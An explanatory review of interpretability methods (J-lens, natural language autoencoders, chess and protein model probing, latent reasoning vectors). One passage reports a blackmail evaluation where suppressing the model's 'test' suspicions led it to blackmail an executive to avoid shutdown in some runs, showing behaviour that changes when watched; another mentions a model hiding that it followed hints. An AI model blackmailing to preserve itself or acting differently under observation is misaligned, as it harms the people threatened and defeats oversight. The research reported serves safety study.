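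Ablating even the widest band left five tasks almost unaffected: answering multiple-choice questions, picking the odd one out, extracting an answer from a passage, classifying sentiment and judging whether a sentence was grammatical. On seven others, the model performed well below the smaller Haiku 4.5: decoding a simple cipher, completing analogies, summarising, trivia, two-step questions, translation and writing sonnets. The remaining two tasks used the same school maths problems with different instructions. The ablation reduced performance much less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly, presumably because the text held the intermediate results.

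The researchers conclude that the J-space supports flexible reasoning and that automatic tasks don't need it. But the five tasks that survived the ablation mostly involve choosing an option or copying a phrase, while the seven it impaired involve producing new words. Trivia questions often require recalling a single fact, which the paper elsewhere lists as an automatic task. So the ablation may partly damage the model's ability to find words. Sparing the ten most likely next tokens reduces this problem but doesn't protect a word the model plans to use later. The researchers say they cannot yet predict which new tasks will need the J-space.

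The researchers also removed selected words in a test where an AI assistant learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. Sonnet's readouts included "fake" and "fictional" early on. After the researchers removed these and related words, the model wrote that this was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%. Blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13. Nanda points out that the intervention may have only stopped the model from writing such words, which would affect its later reasoning. The increase still suggests that the model behaved better partly because it suspected a test.

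### What the lens cannot name

The J-lens has vectors only for concepts that can be written as a single token. In the blackmail test, "blackmail" appeared as the fragment "black", and a reader had to guess the rest. Sonnet's developers tried an extension called the template lens, which has vectors for whole words. For each of about 12,700 words, Claude wrote passages that naturally led up to the word. The researchers averaged the activations just before it and corrected for what all the words had in common. Using the resulting vectors to swap "Tchaikovsky" for "Beethoven" changed the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German, which they couldn't do with the first fragments of the names. But like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes shows the answer too early.

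The failures with number words have two possible causes. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or its working representation of them may not line up with the vectors for number tokens. The experiment can't distinguish between these, and the helices that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in other models would fit either. At least some number vectors do affect Sonnet's output, since swapping them changed the line lengths it stated.

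Noise in the early layers is just as hard to interpret. The first third of the model may hold nothing the model could put into words, or it may hold such content in a form the J-lens can't read. One experiment that didn't use the J-lens supports a real change at about that depth. The researchers blended the embeddings of two countries and put the result into sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". In early layers the activation reflected the blend, but from about layer 38 it was usually close to one country or the other. This doesn't show that the earlier layers hold nothing the model could put into words.

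Most of the model's activity lies outside the J-space. The researchers projected the features of sparse autoencoders through the J-lens. Excluding features that just promote the next token, at most about 15% at any layer pointed clearly to a few words. The others included a feature for the variable in a loop that counts down and one for the first digit of a page range in a citation. Some of these features have a good English description, written by someone who looked at the texts that activate them, but they don't make the model likely to say a particular word.

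### Replications and newer lenses

Nanda, working with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, reproduced several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B using only 25 text samples. They also found that some Chinese phrases that are single tokens in Qwen's vocabulary, such as 什么意思 ("what meaning"), appeared in the J-lens after ambiguous text, like a line of verse that might have been prose. The original paper had not reported this. Steering the model away from these tokens made it worse at working out the context. These preliminary results suggest that tokens for whole phrases can reveal states that single English words do not.

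Nanda regards the J-lens as an approximation to a model's working memory that will miss some concepts and show others that aren't there, and recommends using it to suggest hypotheses rather than confirm them. A commenter on the review had tested a released J-lens on a small Qwen model that sometimes followed hints without mentioning them. The lens scored 0.746 at detecting this behaviour, against 0.690 for a simple method based on word frequencies. The difference was smaller than the margin the commenter had set in advance, but the lens didn't find hidden behaviour in the control examples.

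*J-Lens A Failed Replication on GPT-2* reports that, on this much older model, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested. Using 150 text samples instead of 30 hardly helped. Part of the test measured how highly each lens ranked the correct answer, which is not what the J-lens is for. Anthropic's researchers had also found it worse than the logit lens at predicting the next token in most of Sonnet's layers. But the post reports that the J-lens also did worse on a task that should have suited it. The original experiments used large commercial models, and small models may have less of a J-space to find.

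*Reading into VLM Hallucinations Using the Jacobian Lens* also applies the method to a model that handles images, the open model LLaVA-1.5-7B, which often gave wrong answers to yes-or-no questions about what was in a picture. The right information was readable inside the model, and the model answered almost perfectly when asked to choose between two objects instead. As with Sonnet's line lengths, the form of the question affected what the model did with information it already had.

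Later versions mostly try to reduce noise. *R-lens* introduces a lens that gives clearer readouts in early layers. It leaves the model's ordinary run unchanged and alters only the backward calculation of the Jacobian, for example by treating some of the rescaling factors as constants. In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, added another change, which they call the J++ lens. They had noticed that some positions in a text give very noisy Jacobians, which spoil the average. They therefore group similar activations, compute a Jacobian for each group, and combine the groups with learned weights:

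$$J_\ell^{++}=\sum_g w_g\,J_\ell^{(g)} .$$

If two groups have useful Jacobians and one is mostly noise, the weights might be 0.5, 0.5 and 0, whereas the original lens would include the noise in its average. The J++ lens also uses the R-lens calculation and filters out tokens that appear for no good reason. In Ayonrinde and Lindsey's tests, it found unspoken intermediate steps more reliably than either earlier lens. It is still one matrix per layer, so it should help more with noisy readouts than with concepts that have no single token.

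### Describing an activation in sentences

Even a clean list of words doesn't show how the words relate to each other. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" might describe a fact about spiders or a question about them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that describes an activation in full sentences. Another Anthropic team published it in May 2026, two months before the J-lens paper.

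A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of a token's embedding and writes a description of it. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. If $h$ is the activation, $z$ the description and $\hat h(z)$ the reconstruction, training minimises the squared error, and the score is the share of variance explained:

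$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h(z)\rVert^2,\qquad \text{score}=1-\frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. If guessing the average every time gives an error of 10 and the reconstructor's error is 3, the score is 0.7.

At first the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received a middle-layer activation as input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise many texts. They trained the verbalizer to produce each summary from the activation at the end of the text, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. This gave a score of about 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the verbalizer for descriptions that led to better reconstructions, while the reconstructor kept training on those descriptions. The final scores were between 0.6 and 0.8.

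The team tried the method on the couplet about the carrot and the starving rabbit, this time with Claude Opus 4.6. At the end of the first line, the description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They passed the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. When they added it with enough strength, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the intervention succeeded only about half the time. The description therefore contained information the model used to choose its rhyme.

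The description also included details that were not in the prompt, such as the heading "Foolish poetry!" Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call such inventions confabulations and found that they usually fit the general theme. For example, a description of a passage about a dynasty might name a king whom the passage never mentions. Claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true.

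### What a good reconstruction proves

A high score shows that a description carries a lot of information about the activation, at least for a reconstructor trained to read it, but the description's sentences may still be false. The two networks learn together, so they could develop a code in which a false statement about a king reliably means "a passage about medieval history". The reconstruction would be accurate, but a human reader would be misled. Training starts from real summaries and penalizes drifting too far from ordinary text, which makes such a code less likely, but the reconstruction error alone doesn't rule it out.

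*How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* tests this on Qwen2.5-7B by changing the texts used at the start of training. The descriptions held up fairly well when those texts contained irrelevant statements. But accurate reconstruction did not guarantee plausible descriptions. An autoencoder that started from entirely implausible statements reached nearly the same reconstruction accuracy as one that started from plausible ones, even though 99.3% of the statements it produced were implausible.

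One way to limit private codes is to fix the reconstructor in advance. Anthropic's J-lens team tried this with what they call an oracle lens, which produces short phrases and rebuilds the activation as a sum of the template-lens vectors for those phrases. In the blackmail test, one of its phrases was "expose his affair and", where the J-lens had produced only "black". The drawback is that the oracle lens explained only 31% of the variance on average, after a statistical rescaling.

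Explained variance is also a poor guide to which information affects what a model says. In the experiments on reports, the part of a concept vector outside the J-space held about 93% of the vector's variance but had almost no effect on what the model said. A description that captured only that part would score about 0.93 and miss the part that influenced the report. A natural language autoencoder may also correctly describe something the model would never mention, such as its position on a line, because the verbalizer is meant to help the reconstructor rather than to predict what the model will say.

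The two methods gave different results for an early version of Opus 4.6 that replied in Russian to a distressed message in English containing the word "vodka". The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker before that word. When an AI auditor examined the same conversation with the J-lens, it found no sign of Russian until "vodka". The model still replied in Russian when "vodka" was replaced with "champagne", which favours the autoencoder's account. The descriptions also led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to search the training data, where they found prompts translated into English alongside replies left in the original language.

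## Transformers trained on chess and on proteins

The J-lens and natural language autoencoders both depend on a model that can write. A chess network can output only moves, and a protein model like the ones below outputs only amino acids, so researchers have to describe in their own words what these models compute. They can check their descriptions against the rules of chess and the shapes of proteins, which don't depend on how anyone describes them.

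### A board recovered from a list of moves

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on 64 squares and flipping each other's discs. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained to continue a list of moves with a legal move. The model received only the moves. A nonlinear probe could still read the state of the board from its activations with high accuracy, while linear probes did poorly.

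The linear probes failed because of their labels. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) replaced "black" and "white" with "mine" (the discs of the player to move) and "yours" (the opponent's), and linear probes then worked. To see why, let $c$ be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let $p$ be 1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. The product $m=cp$ is then 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". If the model stores $m$ along one direction, the value for a black disc that isn't flipped changes sign every turn, so no fixed direction represents "black". A nonlinear probe can multiply $m$ by $p$ to recover the colour.

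With the new labels, the linear probes in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reached 90.8% accuracy at the earliest layer and 99.5% in the last few. Editing the stored board with simple vector arithmetic changed which moves the model predicted, so the model uses this information. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and found similar board features in all of them. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account, in which the model first updates its board and then computes the legal moves from it.

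### Looking ahead in Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero is the strongest chess engine based on a neural network. It normally combines the network, which proposes moves, with a search through possible continuations. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues switched off the search and asked whether the network alone considers future moves.

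The version they studied is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, about the size of GPT-2 small. Its tokens are the 64 squares, and each square can attend to every other. The network receives the current position and scores each legal move, using the final vectors at the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on (the target square).

In one puzzle used by Jenner and colleagues, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. They count each player's turn as a move, so the rook move is the third. The network only has to output the first move, but the knight sacrifice makes no sense without the rook move. The researchers selected 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker version of it does not, because rules of thumb were less likely to solve these.

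They then used activation patching. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, that greatly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They patched in activations from the changed board, one square and one layer at a time, and measured how much this lowered the log odds of the correct move, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.

In layer 10, patching the third move's target square (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most damaging other square in each puzzle, excluding the changed square and the first move's target, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would reduce 50% to 37%. In early layers the changed square mattered most, since nothing else in the input differed. In the last layers the first move's target (g6) mattered most, because the network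 reads its answer from there.

Something must therefore carry information from h4 to g6. When the researchers patched one attention head at a time, head 12 in layer 12 had by far the largest effect. Its attention pattern has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries, one for each pair of squares. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest entry was the attention from the first move's target square to the third move's target square. Setting that entry to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the other 4,095 entries to zero together had a much smaller effect.

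Other heads seem to compute what the third move would achieve. Jenner and colleagues found 22 heads whose attention follows the moves of a knight, 27 that follow a bishop and 29 that follow a rook. If the third move was a rook move, the researchers blocked the rook heads from carrying information out of the move's target square, except to the square the rook came from. Blocking the heads for the moving piece in this way lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

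Finally, the researchers trained a probe with the same form as an attention score. If $h_y$ is the activation at square $y$ and $t_1$ is the first move's target, the probability that the third move lands on $y$ is

$$P(t_3=y\mid t_1)=\text{softmax}_y\big(h_y^{\top}U^{\top}V\,h_{t_1}+c\big),$$

where training sets $U$, $V$ and $c$. After layer 12 the probe found the right square 92% of the time. The same probe on an untrained copy of Leela managed 15%, so it was not solving the puzzles by itself.

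These three results support one another well, but only for a particular kind of position. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in puzzles without this pattern. Jenner and colleagues also did not determine the exact algorithm, and they tested only one line of play, so they could not say whether Leela compares several.

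### Longer lines and forgotten answers

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, sorted the puzzles by which moves share a target square. In a "112" puzzle, the first two moves land on one square and the third on another, as in the knight sacrifice. In a "123" puzzle, all three squares differ. Head 12 in layer 12 was the most important head for 112 puzzles, but no single head mattered much for 123 puzzles. Head 12 also mattered more when the line ended in checkmate, while another head in the same layer was more active in longer lines without checkmate.

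The same head also carries information back from the fifth move in some longer puzzles. Probes could detect the seventh move, but not reliably, and Cruz places the limit of the look-ahead near there. To test for competing lines, Cruz collected 609 positions with two roughly equal options. Disrupting the square of the third move in one line often raised the odds of the first move in the other, as one would expect if the network weighs the two lines against each other. Cruz says the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

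The network can also find the right move by looking ahead but not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, adapted the logit lens to Leela to rank moves instead of words at each layer. They checked these rankings by having the layers play one another. Playing strength rose from an Elo rating of 351 for the bare input to 2,268 for the full network, and the last three layers accounted for 60% of the gain.

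In many puzzles, one of Leela's middle layers ranked the winning move first, but its final output was a different move. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", compared with 23,601 solved puzzles that met the same criteria. Nearly half of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate, and 87.3% involve a sacrifice. In 68.3% of them, Leela replaced the winning move with a quiet one.

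The look-ahead seemed to work normally. The third move's target square was again unusually important, the same attention entry carried the information back, and a probe found the third move up to 79% of the time (90% in solved puzzles). Leela's search didn't cause the failures either. When the researchers ran the search that generates Leela's training targets, it put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the correct move.

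The researchers suspected that the late layers favour safe play. To test this, they found the direction in layer 13 that makes Leela more likely to choose moves that reduce the opponent's threats, and shifted the activations in the opposite direction. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the share solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, a gain well above the effect of random directions.

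A preference for safety is probably part of the cause, but the steering did more than recover answers the network had already found. With steering, Leela also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, and it failed 129 that it used to get right. Bold moves are correct more often in puzzles than in ordinary games, so any push towards aggression should help on puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues have not identified the components that implement the preference, and they tested its causes in only one network.

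### Teaching a concept that has no name

Sandmann and colleagues took their measures of safety from Stockfish, a conventional engine whose programmers had written formulas for ideas such as king safety. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that probes could predict many such human concepts from the activations of DeepMind's AlphaZero, which had learned chess only by playing itself. But human concepts may match a network's activations less well in its deeper layers, where it does its most advanced work. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) could read human concepts from the early layers of a 270-million-parameter chess transformer with up to 85% accuracy, but from deeper layers with only 50–65%.

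Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went looking for the concepts that people lack. (The networks in AlphaZero are convolutional, an older design than the transformer, but the method needs only activations.) They treated a concept as a direction $v$ that explains why AlphaZero prefers one plan to another. AlphaZero's search produces a best line and several weaker ones. If $z_t^+$ and $z_t^-$ are the activations after $t$ moves of the best line and of a weaker one, they looked for a sparse vector with

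$$v\cdot z_t^+\;\ge\;v\cdot z_t^-\quad\text{at every step } t.$$

Suppose each activation has two entries, and the activations are (3, 1) and (4, 1) along the best line and (1, 2) and (1, 3) along the weaker one. The vector (1, 0) picks out the first entry of each activation. It meets the condition because 3 and 4 are both greater than 1, and checking this requires no labels.

Most directions found in this way are useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them twice. For each concept, they first trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that fit it, and kept the concept only if that version improved on new positions of the same type. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then tried to rebuild each remaining vector from directions common in AlphaZero's games and, separately, from directions common in grandmasters' games. They dropped the concept unless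 AlphaZero's games gave the better fit, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn some of the concepts. Each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. They received no names or descriptions of the concepts.

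| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural move. AlphaZero first plays it to g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and only then retreats to e3. The pawn move weakens Black's king just enough for White to give up the queen for two lesser pieces a few moves later. Schut and colleagues describe the concept behind this puzzle as exploiting "tactical motifs that leverage the opponent's weaknesses to achieve strategic and prophylactic goals". That description could fit much good chess, and is far less specific than the vector and the examples. They acknowledge that their explanations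 may miss part of the concept.

The study makes it plausible that experts can learn something from a network's activations without anyone putting it into words, and it shows how to check this by testing them on new cases. It's less clear that the grandmasters learned these particular concepts. No comparison group studied other AlphaZero games, so the grandmasters may just have become more willing to consider strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but think it's less likely with players this strong. The experiment on the weaker networks did include a comparison. The concept examples improved play even on random positions, and by more than random examples did, so part of what they teach is evidently general.

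### Features in protein models

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Protein language models treat each amino acid as a token. ESM-2, the most studied of these models, learned by filling in amino acids hidden in natural sequences. Knowing which parts of the chain touch when the protein folds helps with this task, because evolution tends to change those parts together. Some attention heads pick out these contacts. In a 650-million-parameter version of ESM-2, *Protein contacts are already in the attention* (2026) found that about 68% of the strongest long-range links in the best head were real contacts. ProGen2, which predicts each amino acid only from earlier ones, had no comparable group of heads.

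In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the smallest ESM-2 model, which has 8 million parameters. The autoencoders expand the 320 numbers at each position into 10,240 features, most of which are inactive at any given amino acid. To find out what the features respond to, Simon and Zou tested each one against 433 annotations from Swiss-Prot, a database in which experts have marked binding sites, structural motifs and other regions of known proteins.

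The standard score for such a match is F1, which combines precision $P$ (how often the feature is right when it is active) with recall $R$ (how much of the annotated material it finds):

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

One feature was active on just two amino acids in each tyrosine recombinase domain, a region hundreds of amino acids long. Its precision was perfect but its recall was 0.011, for an F1 of 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore calculated recall by domain, counting a domain as found if the feature was active on any part of it. The feature's recall and F1 then rose to 1. This method seems fair for a feature that marks a key position, but a match no longer means that the feature covers the domain.

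With a threshold of 0.5, up to 2,548 features in a layer matched an annotation, together covering 143 different annotations. When the researchers shuffled the model's weights and trained new autoencoders, no features matched a biological annotation, although hundreds still detected particular amino acids. The matches therefore reflect what ESM-2 learned.

Simon and Zou also report that at most 46 neurons per layer matched anything, and they take the gap between matching features and matching neurons as strong evidence of superposition. The raw counts exaggerate this gap because there were 32 times as many features as neurons. As shares, about 25% of features and 14% of neurons matched. The "neurons" were coordinates of the residual stream, a choice that Arora and colleagues criticised in studies of language models. Neurons inside the MLP layers might have matched better.

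### Features that match nothing known

Across the layers, less than 20% of the features match Swiss-Prot annotations. An unmatched feature may respond to a real pattern that the database doesn't record, or it may be an artifact of the autoencoder. Gaps in the records are common. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that one standard collection of short functional motifs held only about 350 in 2025, because finding a motif by experiment is slow.

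Some apparent errors turned out to be gaps of this kind. One InterPLM feature marks a position in a motif called the Nudix box. It was strongly active on a protein without that label in Swiss-Prot, and a second database, InterPro, confirmed that the motif was there. Another feature suggested binding sites in bacterial enzymes where no database had marked any, so further work is needed to check them.

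For features without a match, Simon and Zou had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe each one from examples of proteins that activate it to different degrees. Claude then used each description to predict how strongly new proteins would activate the feature, and the median correlation with the true values was 0.72. But Claude predicted only one number per protein, so a description could lead to accurate predictions by naming the right protein family without explaining which amino acids matter.

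Researchers have since done this on a larger scale. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) uses 16,384 features from a newer model, and GPT-5 agents described each one. Describing every feature is convenient, but it removes the useful distinction between features that match a record and features that nobody can explain. Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) keep that distinction in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*. When a feature helps predict a protein property but has no known function, they treat it as a hypothesis about an unknown mechanism.

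Another way to label features is by geometry. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) relates features to measurements of the folded protein, such as the distance along the chain between amino acids that lie within 12 ångströms of each other. Weakening one such feature in ESM-2 changed the contacts the model predicted, and weakening it more changed them further. *Structure, Not Sequence* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to ESMFold, which predicts three-dimensional structures. It found that the model's representation of amino acid pairs is 91% geometric, while its representation of single amino acids keeps the sequence information.

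InterPLM includes its own causal test, based on collagen, in which every third amino acid is glycine. Simon and Zou took three features that respond to this pattern and activated them on a single glycine in a short sequence. This raised the probability of glycine at a hidden position three places later and, to a lesser extent, at further multiples of three. Activating features that respond to glycine in general changed the probability only at the position where they were activated.

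### A circuit for repeats

*Induction Meets Biology* (2026) describes a repeat-detection circuit, one of the few mechanisms in protein models that researchers have traced step by step. Many proteins contain the same stretch of amino acids twice, often with small differences, and a model can fill in a hidden amino acid by using the other copy.

This resembles the copying that induction heads do in text, with two complications. Suppose a protein contains K L V E and later K I ? E, where each letter is an amino acid and the question mark is a hidden one. An induction head in a text model looks for earlier copies of the current token, but here that token is missing, so the model has to match its neighbours instead. One neighbour also differs, with L (leucine) in the first copy and I (isoleucine) in the second. Leucine and isoleucine are chemically similar, but a search for exact matches would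 miss this.

Parts of the circuit suit both complications. Some attention heads attend at fixed relative positions, which can bring in information about the neighbours, and others favour particular amino acids. Induction heads then use the other copy to raise the probability of the correct amino acid, V in this example.

The paper traced the circuit in two models, ESM-3 and ESM-C. Measurements of how strongly each group of components affects the others showed that induction heads and MLP layers have the largest direct influence on the output. A logit lens showed that in ESM-C the induction heads promote the right answer in the middle layers, and the last MLP layers then make the model more confident in it. In ESM-3, some of the last MLP layers also limit that confidence. The two models come from the same family, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated models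 would be.

Tsui, Talreja and colleagues (2026), in *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders*, take a more general approach called ProtoMech, which uses cross-layer transcoders to trace circuits in ESM-2. The replacement model built from these transcoders recovers 82–89% of ESM-2's performance. That is a good score, but the replacement may skip steps that ESM-2 takes, as with other cross-layer transcoders.

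### What counts as correct

The rules of chess settle some questions completely. Anyone can check that the rook on h4 gives checkmate, and a program can do the same for millions of positions. Most positions have no such proof, so the standard is an engine's evaluation. The grandmasters' answers counted as correct when they matched AlphaZero's moves, so their scores measure agreement with AlphaZero. This standard is reasonable when the engine is far stronger than any person, but it can't reveal the engine's mistakes.

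Researchers who study proteins have better evidence in one respect, because a laboratory can determine a structure or measure a function without a model. But measurements take time, and most proteins have few. Simon and Zou therefore used structures predicted by AlphaFold to check whether the positions where a feature is active lie close together. The experiment that weakened a geometric feature relied on contacts predicted by ESM-2 itself, so it showed that the feature affects the model's prediction but not that the prediction is right.

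Missing records also make errors harder to identify in protein features than in chess features. A program can usually confirm at once that a chess feature is active in a position where it shouldn't be. When a protein feature is active where Swiss-Prot has no label, the feature may be wrong or the database may be incomplete, and both cases count as errors in precision scores.

Testing a feature on a large set of new, labelled data avoids part of this problem. Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, has a feature that its developers associated with prophages, viruses that have inserted themselves into bacterial genomes. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, tested the feature on all the genomes in its test set. In some genomes it was active almost exactly where the prophages were. In others it was noisy, or active in places unrelated to them. Its average score was 0.636, on a scale where 1 is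 perfect and 0 is no better than chance, while a classifier trained on Evo 2's activations scored 0.680. "Prophage" is a useful name for the feature, but someone who had seen only the clean examples would have overestimated how reliably it identifies prophages.

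## Models that reason in vectors instead of text

Leela's look-ahead has to fit into a single pass through 15 layers. A language model can get past that limit by writing out its steps, and latent reasoning does the same with vectors instead of text.

Researchers study latent reasoning with problems like this one. A team has 3 members and recruits 5 more people. Each member then recruits another 2. How many people are on the team? A written solution has three steps: 3 + 5 = 8, then 8 × 2 = 16, then 8 + 16 = 24. A latent reasoner outputs only "24", so researchers have to test whether its vectors represent 8 and 16, and whether the model uses them.

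### Feeding a vector back in

When an ordinary model writes "8", it uses the embedding of that token as its next input. The two most studied latent reasoners, Coconut and CODI, leave out the choice of a token. If $E(x)$ stands for the embeddings of the prompt and $F$ for the transformer, each latent step computes

$$h_t=F\big(E(x),e_1,\dots,e_t\big),\qquad e_{t+1}=g(h_t),$$

where $h_t$ is the final layer's vector at the last position and $e_{t+1}$ is the next input. In Coconut, $g$ leaves the vector unchanged. In CODI, it is a small two-layer network. After a fixed number of steps, usually six, a marker ends the latent phase and the model writes its answer as text.

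A vector can keep information that is lost when the model picks a token. Suppose the model gives "8" a probability of 60% and "9" a probability of 40%. If it writes "8", the next step receives the embedding of "8", which doesn't include those probabilities. The final vector still reflects both options.

Training is the hard part because nobody knows what the vectors should contain. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut, a method that replaces written steps with vectors in stages. The model first learns to write full solutions. In the next stage, two vectors replace the first step, so for the team problem the model would produce two vectors and then write "8 × 2 = 16" and the rest. Later stages replace more steps until the answer is the only text left. The training loss covers only the remaining text,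 so training favors vectors that help predict that text, even if they don't resemble the step they replaced.

With GPT-2 as the base model, Coconut solved 34.1% of the problems in GSM8k, a standard set of school maths questions. A model trained to answer directly solved 16.5%, and one that wrote out its steps solved 42.9%. When trained without the stages, Coconut solved 14.4%.

CODI, from Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, trains one model on two tasks at once. As the teacher, the model writes out the solution. As the student, it produces six vectors and then the answer. A third term in the loss pulls the two together at a single token, the colon in "The answer is:", where the model is about to give its result:

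$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\mathcal{L}_{\text{teacher}}+\beta\mathcal{L}_{\text{student}}+\gamma\,\frac1M\sum_{l=1}^{M}\big|h^{l}_{\text{teacher}}-h^{l}_{\text{student}}\big| .$$

The sum runs over the $M$ layers, and the last term changes only the student's activations. Shen and colleagues leave the final step out of the written solutions. If the solutions included "8 + 16 = 24", the teacher's state at the colon might copy the 24, and the student would learn little about how to calculate it. With CODI, GPT-2 scored 43.7%, nearly matching a GPT-2 that writes its steps (44.1%). Putting the final step back lowered the score to 31.7%, and removing the term that links teacher and student lowered it to 24.5%.

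### One sum in six vectors

The clearest test of what such vectors hold used a CODI model built on Llama 3.2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters. The researchers first checked that the vectors were worth studying. Shen and colleagues had compared CODI on this base model (55.6%) with a separate model trained only on questions and answers (30.9%). But CODI also learns from written solutions, which might make it better at maths even when it doesn't use its vectors. The fairer comparison is one model that can answer in three ways:

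| Test | Directly | After written steps | After six vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k | 36.7% | 42.1% | 41.6% |
| MultiArith (sums in several steps) | 67.8% | 80.4% | 83.3% |
| SVAMP (simple word problems) | 45.8% | 48.5% | 48.5% |
| CommonsenseQA | 67.2% | 64.8% | 66.9% |

On GSM8k, the gain from the vectors shrinks from 25 points to 5, which is still a real gain. The gain on MultiArith is large.

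For the analysis, the researchers wrote 20 templates like the team problem and filled them with numbers from 1 to 10. A logit lens on the vectors showed the first intermediate value (8 in the example) at the third vector and the second (16) at the fifth. Most of the other readouts made little sense. The final answer, 24, did not appear, which is expected because the training solutions stop before the last step. The intermediate values also appeared with high probability on problems the model got wrong.

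They then used activation patching, replacing one vector in each problem with its average over other problems. Accuracy fell only when those problems had a different intermediate value and the replaced vector was the third or the fifth. This comparison is well designed because both kinds of replacement come from other problems and disturb the model about equally, but differ in the intermediate value.

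An even stricter test is to predict the new answer. If the fifth vector comes from problems where the second value is 12, the answer to the team problem should be 8 + 12 = 20. The model gave the predicted answer far more often than with the original vector or a random one, but still not very often. One reason is that the model can partly work out the sum from 3, 5 and 2, which are still in the prompt.

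To block that route, the researchers averaged the activations at the prompt's numbers over 50 versions of each template. The model then almost never answered correctly. Restoring the original vectors raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% on intact prompts. Vectors from unrelated problems worked just as well if they had the same intermediate values, but otherwise restored no accuracy. So the model uses these vectors mostly for the two intermediate values, and much of its accuracy still depends on reading the prompt directly.

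### What happens to longer chains

*Scratchpad Thinking*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, found a similar pattern in CODI, in which steps that store numbers alternate with steps that compute. Disturbing the features for numbers did the most damage at the storage steps, and when the model was forced to answer early, its accuracy jumped just after the computing steps. The paper places storage at the even-numbered steps, while the Llama experiment placed it at the third and fifth vectors. This is probably a difference in counting, since the Llama researchers count the vector produced at the opening marker as the first.

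Alternating in this way uses up two vectors per value, so six vectors can't hold a long chain. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained small CODI models on a task where they could set the length exactly. The model receives numbers $x_1, x_2, \dots$ and has to compute

$$s_1=x_1,\qquad s_t=s_{t-1}\,x_t+1 \pmod{50}.$$

For the inputs 3, 4 and 7, the intermediate value is 3 × 4 + 1 = 13, and the answer is 13 × 7 + 1 = 92, which is 42 after subtracting 50.

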